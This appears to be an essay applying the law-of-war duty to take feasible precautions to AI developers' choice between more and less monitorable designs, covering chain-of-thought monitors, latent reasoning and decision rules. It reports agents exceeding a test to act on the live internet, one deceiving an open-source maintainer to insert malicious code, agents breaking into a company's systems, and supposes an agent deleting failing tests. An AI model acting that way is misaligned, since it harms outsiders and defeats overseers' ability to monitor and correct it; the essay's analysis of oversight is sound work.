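# Could the duty to take feasible precautions in attack guide the choice between AI oversight designs?

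## The duty on attackers and the choice facing AI developers

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits how armed forces may fight and includes a duty to take precautions in attack. Even when a target is lawful, the attacker must look for ways of striking it that would hurt fewer civilians and use them where feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances at the time. The main source of this duty is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

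A company that trains and runs the most capable AI systems (a developer) faces a similar decision. It can build a system so that people see much of what the system is doing, or so that they see less, and the less visible version may be cheaper to run or better at its work. If the system then does damage, some of the harm can fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Lawyers and soldiers have spent decades working out what an attacker owes bystanders when there are several ways to achieve the same goal, and their answer might guide developers too. No published work seems to have applied the duty to AI oversight, so the argument for doing so still needs testing. It has at least one obvious weakness, since the law permits soldiers to kill in war and gives developers no such permission.

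### Three rules for an attacker

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot at the edge of a town. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military targets. These include enemy soldiers and any object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. Houses, schools and clinics ordinarily don't qualify, though a school can lose its protection if troops use it as a barracks. A depot full of shells clearly qualifies, but the commander still has to make sure that the building is a depot and not, say, a grain store. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists that check among the precautions in its online casebook.

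Even when the target is lawful, the blast may kill people in nearby houses. Such deaths are incidental harm, which means harm to civilians or their property that an attack on a lawful target causes as a side effect. The law allows some incidental harm, but under the rule of proportionality the commander must call off the attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against destroyed shells, and two careful officers can disagree about a given strike. The judgement still has a simple form, because the commander checks a single plan against a limit.

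Suppose the staff expect four civilian deaths, the depot supplies a whole stretch of the front, and the plan breaks neither distinction nor proportionality. The commander must still take feasible precautions. If the same aircraft could destroy the depot after dark, when the workshop next door is empty, or with a smaller bomb, the commander must choose that option wherever it is feasible. An otherwise lawful strike becomes unlawful once a less harmful way of doing the same job is practical. Other precautions in the casebook include warning civilians when circumstances permit and, where the attacker has a choice of targets, picking the one that endangers civilians least. Most of the argument is over the word "feasible", and the ICRC describes its practical meaning as controversial in many cases. The considerations it lists include the urgency of destroying the target and the accuracy of the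 available weapons, but also burdens on the attacker, such as the risk to its own forces and the need to keep certain weapons for later.

### Oversight designs and what a monitor reads

An oversight design is the set of choices in building and running an AI system that determine how well people can see and stop what it does. Developers make some of these choices early, when they choose the model's architecture (the arrangement of computations inside it) and how to train it. They make others once the system is in use, such as what it is allowed to access on the internet, which records staff keep, and whether anyone checks an action before it takes effect. These choices matter more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, running programs and using websites.

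A monitor is a person or system that reads an AI system's actions or reasoning and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Agents produce a great deal of material, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to use a second language model as the monitor. Developers also combine monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with automatic probes of the model's internal state, then uses a reviewing model and an investigating agent, and ends with human responders. How well monitoring works also depends on the system being monitored. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what a given system is doing and whether it is misbehaving. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release,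 uses much the same definition.

There are several things to read. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a study with 25 expert interviews, lists four, one of them being the messages that agents send to each other. The other three matter for a single system:

- Actions are what the system does to the world outside it, such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email. They are the most direct evidence of conduct, but a single action can look innocent to a monitor that does not know the plan behind it.
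- The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It often contains the plan.
- Internal activations are the numbers inside the model as it computes. All of the model's processing passes through them, but nobody can read them the way one reads a sentence, and monitors need special tools to pick out patterns.

Models write a chain of thought because it makes them better at hard problems, and the benefit to oversight is a by-product. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much computing in a single step, a limit researchers call its depth. A hard problem needs more than one step, so the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues, much as a person doing long multiplication writes down the carries. Because these notes are in ordinary language, a monitor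 can read them too.

A model's chains of thought are not a full record of what goes on inside it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, recommended investing in monitoring them, while acknowledging that this misses some misbehaviour and warning that it may be fragile. One reason for the fragility is that a monitor can read the reasoning only for as long as the model has to write it down.

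Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers and does not write as text. Journalists and researchers often call it "neuralese".

### Why a developer might choose the design that is harder to monitor

Developers could build the same agent with either of two designs. In the written design, the model passes its input through its layers of computation once, produces a piece of text, and repeats, so a long piece of reasoning leaves a long written record. In the looped design, which engineers call "recurrent depth" or a "looped transformer", the model sends its internal results back through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text. The looped model does more computation for each piece of text without needing more layers, and it relies less on written reasoning.

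Hashim points out that the looped design lets a developer get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that it can also cut the computing power needed for each request, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models. But intermediate results that the written design would have put into text stay in the numbers. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that keeps failing its tests. Under the written design, its notes might include the idea of deleting the tests instead, and a monitor could step in before the agent did so. Under the looped design, the monitor might have no evidence of the plan until the agent deleted the tests.

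The example is close to a real case. In September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Hashim recounts that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 that could do little in one step. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning and is well short of a fully latent design. But later that month InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Astra's system card, where OpenAI publishes its test results for the model, recorded a substantial decline in chain-of-thought monitorability.

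The loop does not account for all of that decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two rough indicators: how much a model can work out without writing anything, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Some architectural changes and better basic training in predicting text both raised the first. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both raise the second. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. A developer can therefore lose monitorability unintentionally, just by building a better model. The loop is a useful example mainly because somebody had to decide to use it.

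The gain is just as hard to attribute to the loop. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The two models differ in many ways, so these figures cannot show what recurrent depth contributed.

Developers know about the pressure. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up to work on safety, warns that technical and commercial pressures could make it impossible to monitor an AI's reasoning through its chain of thought. Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which might copy the technique and take it further.

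### An incident in July 2026

An incident in the summer of 2026 made the risk to outsiders clearer. In a routine test, UK AISI had agents attempt a cyber-security challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and set about deceiving its maintainer, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The attempt failed because a human maintainer spotted and refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

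The numbers are weak evidence of how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. In its first account, the institute said it could not tell to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional.

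The incident is better evidence about oversight design, even though UK AISI is a tester and not a developer. The institute wanted to find the limits of what the models could do. It had more than one way to pursue that aim, and by its own account it already used finer controls on internet access in its other evaluations. It had not set up a monitor to watch this test as it ran, and general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic after the fact. UK AISI writes that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The problem was that nobody was reading the models' output in time, and latent reasoning had no evident part in it.

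In another case that summer, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists further incidents from that year, including a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department.

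### What the commander and the developer have in common

Attackers and AI developers both pursue aims that the rules around them allow, such as destroying a depot or building a more capable system, and both usually have several ways to reach them. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* gives a reason to think that developers' alternatives are real. Instead of a larger model that reasons briefly, a developer could run a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model could match the larger one's capabilities and be easier to monitor, but it would use more compute. In both cases, part of the harm falls on outsiders who had no say, such as the family beside the depot or the maintainer of the open-source project. "Outside harm" here means expected harm from an AI system to people who did not choose to run the risk. It is the counterpart of incidental harm in an attack, except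 that a bomb does its damage directly, while poor monitorability only makes damage from some other cause more likely to go unnoticed.

The comparison is useful because people now argue about designs like Astra's by asking whether a single design crosses a limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki answered, in effect, that OpenAI had kept the depth small. Like an argument about proportionality, this one can continue as long as people disagree about where the limit lies. Applying the duty to take precautions would instead mean asking whether OpenAI had a practicable alternative design that would have given it much the same capability with less risk to outsiders.

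A developer might fail that test with a system that everyone considers safe enough, if a safer one was available and the developer had no good reason to reject it. It might also pass with a system that is harder to monitor than the last. The duty is therefore more lenient than the position of O'Keefe and Winter, who write that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". An attacker may cause some incidental harm when there is no feasible way to avoid it, and a developer under the same duty could give up some monitorability when there is no feasible way to keep it.

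## How the duty to choose the less harmful means works in war

The duty to take precautions consists of several duties in one article of Additional Protocol I, and some are much more demanding than others. One applies only when two targets would yield the same military gain, while another applies to every attack and is limited only by what is feasible. The difference matters when applying the duty to AI, because a developer's safer design will seldom be exactly as capable or as cheap as the riskier one.

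Article 57 addresses its main rules to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland reportedly took this to mean officers at battalion level and above. Vaios Koutroulis, an international lawyer writing in the College of Europe and ICRC's *Urban Warfare* (2016), finds no support for that limit in the article's text. He prefers the British military manual's view that the duty falls on anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire without orders.

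### Constant care and checking the target

The article opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that these operations include troop movements as well as attacks, so a commander who sends tanks through a village owes the villagers care before anyone fires. Some lawyers read the duty more narrowly, as an introduction to the specific rules on attacks that follow it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, favour the wider reading. So does the International Law Association (ILA) study group (2017), in *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare*, which describes constant care as a duty of diligence that grows with the risk to civilians.

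Constant care forbids planning an operation without thinking about civilians at all, but it does not name any particular step that a commander must take. Neuman (2017) adds in *Considering the Principle of Precautions* that it does not oblige commanders to put civilians first when that would conflict with reasonable military needs. Neuman is a former head of the Israeli army's international law department and was giving a personal view.

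The first specific duty, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Quéguiner explains that a state need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but its commanders must systematically use the best means reasonably available to them. If one method fails, they have to consider others. In *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, Griffiths (2021), a British Army major, gives the example of drones that cannot see through dust or smoke. The commander cannot simply go ahead without them and may have to send soldiers to look. The ILA study group concludes that the attack must not take place if none of the available methods can establish that the target is military.

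The commander also cannot stop checking as soon as there is enough evidence to call the target lawful. Schmitt and Schauss argue that an attacker whose remaining doubt is more than speculation must use whatever further checks are feasible. Neuman writes that intelligence about a bunker that took years to build may still be good enough months later, while a report that a senior fighter was in a certain house becomes unreliable much sooner, because the fighter may have left. Neuman says the commander should also consider how many civilians would be in danger if the identification were wrong, whether the delay might ruin the attack, and what else the army needs its drones for.

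Quéguiner doubts that some American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 met the standard. According to a Human Rights Watch report that the article relies on, the attackers located their targets by tracing satellite phones, but a phone is not always with its owner.

### Choosing how to strike

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) contains the duty that most resembles a choice between oversight designs. It requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" when they choose their means and methods, so that they avoid incidental harm or at least keep it as low as they can. Means are weapons, and methods are the ways of using them. An early commentary on the Protocol reduced this to a duty to bomb as accurately as feasible in populated places. Quéguiner finds that much too narrow, since the article doesn't confine the duty to towns and an attacker can change many things besides accuracy.

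Attackers can reduce the harm to civilians by choosing when to attack. During the Second World War, Allied aircraft bombed factories in German-occupied countries at times when the workers were away. In 2003, American forces in Iraq tried where possible to bomb urban areas at night, after people had left the streets. Attackers can also choose where to fight. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 dropped the idea of landing at Kuwait City, partly because it would have led to fighting in the streets, and left the Iraqi troops the option of coming out to fight in the desert. In the same war, pilots were advised to attack bridges in towns lengthwise, in the hope that any bombs that missed would fall in the river and not on houses.

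Koutroulis gives more examples of precautions in planning an attack. In 1991 American planners searched a six-mile area around each target in Baghdad for schools, hospitals and mosques. A fuse that sets off the bomb a few milliseconds after impact can reduce the spread of fragments. Planners also have to allow for how weapons behave in practice. If a type of guided bomb tends to fall short, they should choose a line of approach on which a bomb that falls short would do the least damage.

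These examples show what precautions look like better than they show how much attackers will give up for them. Quéguiner concedes that the Allies were thinking mainly of their compatriots in the occupied countries, and they took no such care elsewhere. The American report on the 1991 war described urban combat as harmful to the attacker as well as to civilians, so avoiding Kuwait City was good tactics anyway. To make use of this overlap between military and civilian interests, the ILA study group recommends presenting verification to commanders as a way to know the battlefield better and avoid wasting firepower, since commanders who see it only as a concession to civilians are more likely to find reasons to skip it.

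The duty protects civilians and their property, not enemy fighters. In a separate debate, the ICRC and some scholars have said that attackers should also use the least harmful means against fighters, for example by capturing them when that would be safe. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) reply in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* that even Additional Protocol I, the most humanitarian treaty on the subject, imposes no such duty, and that hesitation in combat puts a soldier's own side at risk. Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), the commander at the depot may have to use a smaller bomb to protect the family next door, but not to protect the sentries inside.

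It makes sense to take these steps before checking proportionality. Neuman recommends teaching the rules in that order, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm from an attack until its time, weapon and angle are settled.

### Choosing between targets

When an attacker could gain "a similar military advantage" from any of several targets, Article 57(3) requires it to choose the one that is likely to put civilians and their property in least danger. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that wants to cut the enemy's telephone links. If cutting the lines far from any town would work equally well, the army may not bomb the telephone exchange. Schmitt and Schauss similarly note that disabling the wires that serve a military site may spare the generating station on which a whole population depends.

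The ICRC only recommended the rule in its 1956 draft, and the Protocol made it binding. The rule is still less firmly established in law than the other precautions. The United States has not joined the Protocol and, as Schmitt and Schauss report, does not accept that Article 57(3) is part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Quéguiner also acknowledges doubts about whether two targets often offer the same advantage in practice, although decentralised communication networks may give attackers more such choices.

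Article 57(3) applies only when the possible targets offer a similar military advantage. Suppose the commander could stop the shells from reaching the front by bombing either the depot at the edge of town or a bridge on the road out of town. Nobody lives near the bridge. If losing the bridge would delay the enemy for as long as losing the depot, the commander must choose the bridge. But if engineers could repair the bridge in two days, the advantage would no longer be similar, and Article 57(3) would not require the commander to choose the bridge, however many lives that would save.

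Article 57(2)(a)(ii) contains no such condition. Once the commander has chosen to attack the depot, they may have to use the smaller bomb even if it is slightly less likely to destroy every shell. Schmitt and Schauss treat this loss of certainty as one consideration among several in judging feasibility. The ILA study group reasons in the same way about warnings to civilians. Almost any warning puts the attacker at some disadvantage, so if every slight tactical loss were an excuse, attackers would almost never have to give one.

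In practice, Articles 57(2)(a)(ii) and 57(3) are closer than their wording suggests. A large loss of military effect can make a precaution infeasible, and Schmitt and Schauss argue that feasibility limits Article 57(3) too, because it would be odd to make an attacker run great risks to reach a different target for a marginal gain in safety. They also take the word "similar" in Article 57(3) as a sign of how much weight the whole article gives to military concerns. Still, the starting points differ. A developer who borrowed Article 57(3) could reject any safer design that was noticeably less capable, but under Article 57(2)(a)(ii) would have to explain why the loss of capability made the safer design impractical.

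### Must an attacker use precision weapons?

Guided bombs can sometimes strike within a metre of the chosen point, but they cost more than unguided ones and armies have fewer of them. After the 1991 Gulf War showed what they could do, the lawyer Danielle Infeld asked whether a country that owned such weapons had to use them. She answered, in a passage Quéguiner quotes, that the law of war does not regulate which weapon to use against a given target and requires only proportionality. Most legal writers of the time leaned towards the same view, and the Australian military manual called the choice of weapon a command decision.

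Quéguiner objects that proportionality is not the only limit on the choice of weapon, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) also applies. He concludes that states have no legal obligation to buy the most precise weapons on the market, even if they can afford them, but that their forces must, where practically possible, use any such weapons they already have.

Later sceptics make a more careful claim. Koutroulis quotes William Boothby, who holds that the law never obliges an attacker to use a specific weapon, and Yoram Dinstein, who sees no duty to use expensive "smart bombs" where cheaper "dumb bombs" will do. Koutroulis accepts both claims but limits them. An attacker need not use a guided bomb if an unguided one would cause no more civilian harm. In a city, though, the attacker will find that hard to show, and choosing the less discriminating weapon when the other is available would then break the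 duty.

On this reading, the duty concerns the harm a weapon would do, regardless of its technology. The ILA study group notes that a guided 1,000-pound bomb may well destroy more than an unguided 250-pound one. It rejects any general duty to use the most precise weapon in the arsenal, but holds that an attacker must use a guided weapon when doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian casualties. Griffiths explains why using one in a city may not be feasible. Crowded radio frequencies can disrupt the bomb's navigation, gusts between tall buildings can blow it off course, and precision is of little use if the attacker does not know where the enemy is.

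Scarcity is another reason to hold back guided weapons. Neuman accepts that a commander with few of them may save them for the attacks that need them most, or for later in a long war. Griffiths adds that the commander may still have to use one today if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage of not having it later.

Some lawyers object that such a duty is unfair to richer states. The law of war is supposed to treat both sides equally, yet an air force with guided bombs would break the law by dropping an unguided one in circumstances where a poorer enemy could do so lawfully. Dinstein calls this an inadmissible bias. Quéguiner, borrowing from the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, answers that the rules exist to protect civilians, and that excusing one side's carelessness because its opponent has no choice of weapons would defeat that purpose. This seems a good answer. Both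 sides are under the same rule, to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the weapons and other means each side has.

States might also avoid the duty by not developing accurate weapons. Quéguiner replies that they will want them anyway, because the advantages of precision are military first and humanitarian second. That is probably right about bombs, but only because hitting the target also helps the attacker. If a piece of equipment did nothing except spare civilians, a state could escape the duty by never acquiring it, and the law as Quéguiner describes it would not prevent this. An AI developer who saw no commercial use for a more monitorable design might escape a similar duty by never building one.

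### What "feasible" means

The Protocol does not define "feasible" because, according to Griffiths, the delegates who negotiated it in the 1970s could not agree on a definition. Some wanted to keep their armies free to act, and others wanted to restrain the great powers. Schmitt and Schauss trace the wording back to 1956, when the ICRC proposed that attackers take "all possible precautions". A 1972 draft also stated the duty in absolute terms. Several government experts protested that no army could work under such a rule and asked for "reasonable precautions" instead. The delegates chose "feasible" because some of them thought "reasonable" was too subjective.

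The definition of feasible precautions that most lawyers now use comes from a 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons. It covers precautions that are "practicable or practically possible" in the situation the attacker faces, and it counts both humanitarian and military considerations as part of that situation. Britain, France, Canada and several other states have adopted the same meaning for Article 57. Quéguiner recounts that when Britain signed Additional Protocol I, which contains Article 57, it offered a definition that mentioned only the success of military operations. Critics feared that this would let armies always put their own interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol.

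A precaution can therefore be infeasible even when it is physically possible, if the military disadvantage is too great for what civilians would gain. But the ILA study group reads Article 57 as a presumption in favour of taking precautions, which an attacker can rebut only in exceptional cases by showing that they were not feasible. The treaty gives no formula for weighing military disadvantage against the benefit to civilians.

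Military manuals give commanders lists of things to consider. The ILA study group reproduces the British and American ones, which overlap only in part.

| Consideration | British manual | American manual |
|---|---|---|
| The mission | Importance of the target and urgency of the situation | Effect of the precaution on accomplishing the mission |
| The target | What the enemy uses it for and when; whether it contains anything dangerous | Not listed |
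| Weapons and conditions | Range, accuracy and blast of the available weapons; terrain, weather, time of day | Not listed |
| Civilians | How near they are; possible release of hazardous substances | How likely the precaution is to help them, and how much |
| The attacker's own forces | Risk to troops under each option | Risk to forces, and other security risks |
| Cost | Not listed | Time, resources or money |
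| Later choices | Not listed | Whether the precaution rules out other courses of action |

Neither list is exhaustive, and neither gives weights to its entries. The most disputed entry is the American mention of money, for which the ILA study group sees no basis in the law. In its view, once a state has bought equipment and supplied it to its forces, they must use it if it is available, makes military sense and will reduce civilian harm. The members worried that financial reasons are remote from the battlefield and easy to manipulate, but they allowed a commander to save a weapon that is in short supply and hard to replace. This distinction separates a commander who needs the last guided bomb for tomorrow's attack from one who only wants to stay within a budget. It is less clear than it sounds, though, because a weapon's expense is often the reason it is in short supply.

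Lawyers judge feasibility by what the attacker knew, or should have known, at the time. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them. An honest mistake after proper precautions is not a violation, nor is a bomb going astray because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. Quéguiner distinguishes such cases from negligence, for which a state is responsible.

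Neuman describes an Israeli air strike on a house where the leaders of an armed group were meeting. To reduce the danger to civilians, the attackers aimed at one floor only. The leaders were on another floor and survived. The attackers could not know the outcome in advance, so the failure does not show that the precaution was a mistake. Neuman concludes that if a commander reasonably expects that destroying the whole building would be much more likely to succeed, the duty to take precautions does not require a strike on one floor, although the attack must still satisfy the other rules, including proportionality. A slightly better chance of success would be a weaker reason to destroy a house with families in it.

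The test for all these judgements, as the ILA study group puts it, is whether a reasonable commander in the same situation would have made the same assessment of what was feasible. A commander's sincere belief is therefore not enough. The standard also varies with the time and help available. Neuman points out that someone responding to an immediate threat has a few moments and the weapons at hand, while staff planning an attack in advance can consult lawyers, intelligence officers and engineers. A rough decision can therefore comply with the rule when made under immediate threat but breach it when made by those planning staff.

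The delegates avoided the word "reasonable" because they thought it was too subjective. The ILA study group agreed with experts who thought the difference between "feasible" and "reasonable" had little practical importance. Judging commanders by what is reasonable brings back much of the room for judgement that the delegates had hoped to limit, and lawyers who review an attack may have trouble concluding that no reasonable officer would have made the same choice.

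### How much risk soldiers must accept

The danger to the attacker's own troops appears on both lists and causes the most serious disagreement. A pilot who flies low can see the target better but is easier to shoot down. Some writers hold that soldiers never have to accept added risk for the sake of civilians, so any precaution that increases the danger to soldiers is infeasible. Schmitt and Schauss call this position extreme. They would have the commander weigh the severity and likelihood of harm to the soldiers against the danger to civilians. The ILA study group likewise treats the protection of troops as one factor among many. Neuman gives it more weight, but even his example concerns a commander who refuses to send in ground forces because the risk to them would be much higher than in an air strike.

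Lawyers also disagree about where the soldiers' safety belongs in the analysis. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an international group of experts' account of the law on cyber operations, considers an attacker who decides not to map the enemy's networks beforehand, for fear of revealing something that would help a counter-attack. A minority of the experts would have let the attacker count the protection of its own forces in the proportionality calculation. The majority rejected this, holding that protecting those forces is relevant to whether a precaution is feasible but does not add to the attack's military advantage.

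Whether the crew's safety counts as a military advantage can determine whether an attack is lawful. Suppose that bombing the depot from a great height would protect the aircrew but would be likely to kill six civilians, while a low attack would be likely to kill two. If the crew's safety counted as a military advantage, more civilian deaths would be lawful. On the majority's view, it can justify choosing the high attack over the low one if the low one is dangerous enough to be infeasible. The six deaths must still be acceptable relative to the value of destroying the depot, and the crew's safety does not count towards that value.

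None of this settles how much risk makes a precaution infeasible. Philosophers argued about that after the Gaza war of 2008 and 2009. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, had written a doctrine for fighting terrorists who operate among civilians. Michael Walzer, who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, asked them how much risk soldiers must take to reduce the risks they impose on civilians (quoted in Kasher and Yadlin 2016). The blog post *Ghosts of Gaza* reports two of their arguments. The first is that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", whose life the state has no right to undervalue. The second is that when terrorists hide among civilians, the terrorists are to blame for the deaths that follow.

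Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit thought that this doctrine put the safety of one's own soldiers ahead of the safety of foreign civilians and weakened the distinction between combatants and noncombatants. They proposed that a commander should instead decide how much civilian harm is acceptable as if the endangered civilians were citizens of the commander's own state. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) calls this the as-if thesis. In their reply to Avineri and Sternhell (2009), Margalit and Walzer explained that they were not asking states to treat foreigners like citizens in every way. The United States, for example, does not owe Afghans health care or schools. The thesis covers only the harm that an army itself inflicts.

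Much of the exchange was about whether a state's duties to civilians depend on its having "effective control" of the territory where they live. Kasher and Yadlin had argued that they do. Margalit and Walzer, in their reply to Kasher and Yadlin (2009), called this misleading, because an army never controls the ground it is attacking and would not need to attack if it did. They asked readers to imagine that the armed group Hezbollah had seized Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. Israel would no longer control Manara, but few people would say that its soldiers could therefore avoid all risk to themselves at the expense of the Israelis inside. If the soldiers would still have duties to those civilians, a lack of control cannot release them from duties to civilians in Gaza.

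A letter to the *New York Review of Books* objected that professional soldiers may have accepted danger as part of the job, but most Israeli soldiers are conscripts. The objection has some force against an argument from consent, but less against the as-if thesis, which rests on what soldiers do to other people and would apply to a conscript who drops a bomb as much as to a volunteer.

By 2016 the two sides had not come much closer. Walzer (2016) read Kasher and Yadlin as allowing no risk to soldiers beyond what the military situation itself produces. He demanded some additional risk, of the kind that American bomber crews took in the Second World War when they flew by day to aim better. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, describes this as the traditional view in just war theory. On this view, soldiers must accept greater danger to spare civilians up to a certain point, but nobody agrees where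 that point lies. Similarly, the lawyers who treat force protection as one factor among many can reject the claim that soldiers owe civilians no extra risk, but cannot say how much soldiers owe.

David Luban came closest to giving a figure. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), he defends a version of Walzer's conclusion on different grounds and would limit the risk that soldiers shift on to civilians to a ratio of one to one. He also responds to two arguments for valuing soldiers more highly, one of which is that a soldier is a military asset as well as a human being, so losing one is a double loss. Luban answers that civilians are useful to other people too, yet the argument counts only soldiers twice.

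The second argument is that a public that cannot bear casualties may stop supporting the war, so keeping soldiers safe becomes a military necessity. Luban replies that a country's obligation to fight well would then weaken as its will to fight weakened.

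## Three ways to write the duty as a decision rule

Article 57 does not specify how much military effect an attacker must give up to spare civilians. Its wording supports at least three answers, and a developer could turn each into a rule for choosing from a list of designs. The rules lead to different choices when the safer design is a little worse at its job, which is the case developers argue about.

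### What the rules compare

The developer starts with a list of feasible designs. Each has a capability score, which measures how well the finished system does its job, and an expected outside harm.

Every design on the list has to do the same job. Philosophers place a similar limit on the alternatives to a war. The United States might have done more good by spending the cost of the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, argues that this does not make the war unnecessary, because aid was not another way to achieve the war's aim. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, agrees that necessity concerns different means to one end, although choosing a worse end may be wrong for other reasons. A developer planning a coding agent would therefore compare it with other coding agents, not with a flood-forecasting system.

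Expected harm is what a reasonable person would predict from the evidence available at the time, weighting each possible outcome by its likelihood. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, defends this standard with two cases. In one, a man shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised a barrier between them. In the other, he throws a grenade when he could have used a rifle, and by luck neither the attacker nor a bystander dies. Judged by the evidence, the shot was necessary but the grenade was not. Lazar adds that if all the facts counted, killing in self-defence would almost never be necessary, since there is nearly always some way to disable an attacker, even if the defender doesn't know of it. Under the expected-harm standard, a developer could not defend a risky design by pointing out that nothing had gone wrong yet.

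Write c(x) for the capability score of a design x, and h(x) for its expected outside harm. The three rules are then:

- The similar-advantage rule bars a design if a less harmful one is about as capable. Given a tolerance of t points, it bars x when some feasible design y has h(y) < h(x) and c(y) ≥ c(x) − t.
- The floor rule requires the least harmful design that is capable enough. Given a floor of f points, the developer takes the design with the smallest h(x) among those with c(x) ≥ f.
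- The weighing rule bars a design if switching to a less harmful one would avert enough harm for the capability it costs. Given a rate r, it bars x when some less harmful design y has h(x) − h(y) > r × (c(x) − c(y)).

The rate r is how much outside harm the developer may accept for one more point of capability, so a high rate favours the more capable designs.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose an agent built to any of three designs would attempt ten equally serious harmful acts against outsiders each year, and a monitor would stop some of them.

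| Design (all figures invented) | Capability score | Harmful acts that get through each year |
|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | 100 | 6 |
| Text reasoning | 97 | 3 |
| Smaller model reasoning at length | 94 | 1 |

If the text design had also scored 100, all three rules would have rejected latent reasoning, provided the floor was no higher than 100. McMahan describes a similarly easy choice between two weapons. Either would stop an enemy fighter who is about to kill 1,000 soldiers, but one causes an injury that soon heals and the other causes pain for life. Lifelong pain for one attacker is not excessive when it saves 1,000 people, but it is unnecessary because the milder weapon works just as well.

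### Designs that are about as capable

The similar-advantage rule comes from Article 57(3), on choosing between targets of "similar" military advantage. The tolerance t is the largest gap at which two designs still count as similar. With a tolerance of 3 points, the rule bars latent reasoning, because the text design is only 3 points behind and lets half as many harmful acts through. It then bars the text design, because the smaller model is only 3 points behind that. The developer has to use the smaller model, even though it is 6 points behind latent reasoning, too far for the rule to count the two as similar.

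This happens because similarity does not carry over from one pair to the next. If the text design had never existed, the rule would have let the developer use latent reasoning. Adding the text design to the list rules out latent reasoning, yet the rule does not allow the text design either. A longer list makes the problem worse. Ten steps of 3 points would take the developer from 100 down to 70, even if each step averted almost no harm. A developer who wanted to keep the latent design would also have a reason to avoid developing any design that scored between 94 and 100.

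One way to stop the slide is to compare every design with the most capable one. Lazar reads Article 57(3) as requiring attackers to take the least harmful option only if its advantage is similar to that of the best lawful option. In the example, the text design is close enough to the top score and the smaller model is not, so the developer may stop at text reasoning. But this rule sets a floor 3 points below the best available score, and the floor moves whenever that score does. Suppose engineers develop a deeper latent design that scores 103 and lets nine harmful acts through. The floor rises to 100, the text design no longer counts as similar, and the developer may go back to the original latent design. The harm to outsiders then doubles from three acts to six, though the text design has not changed.

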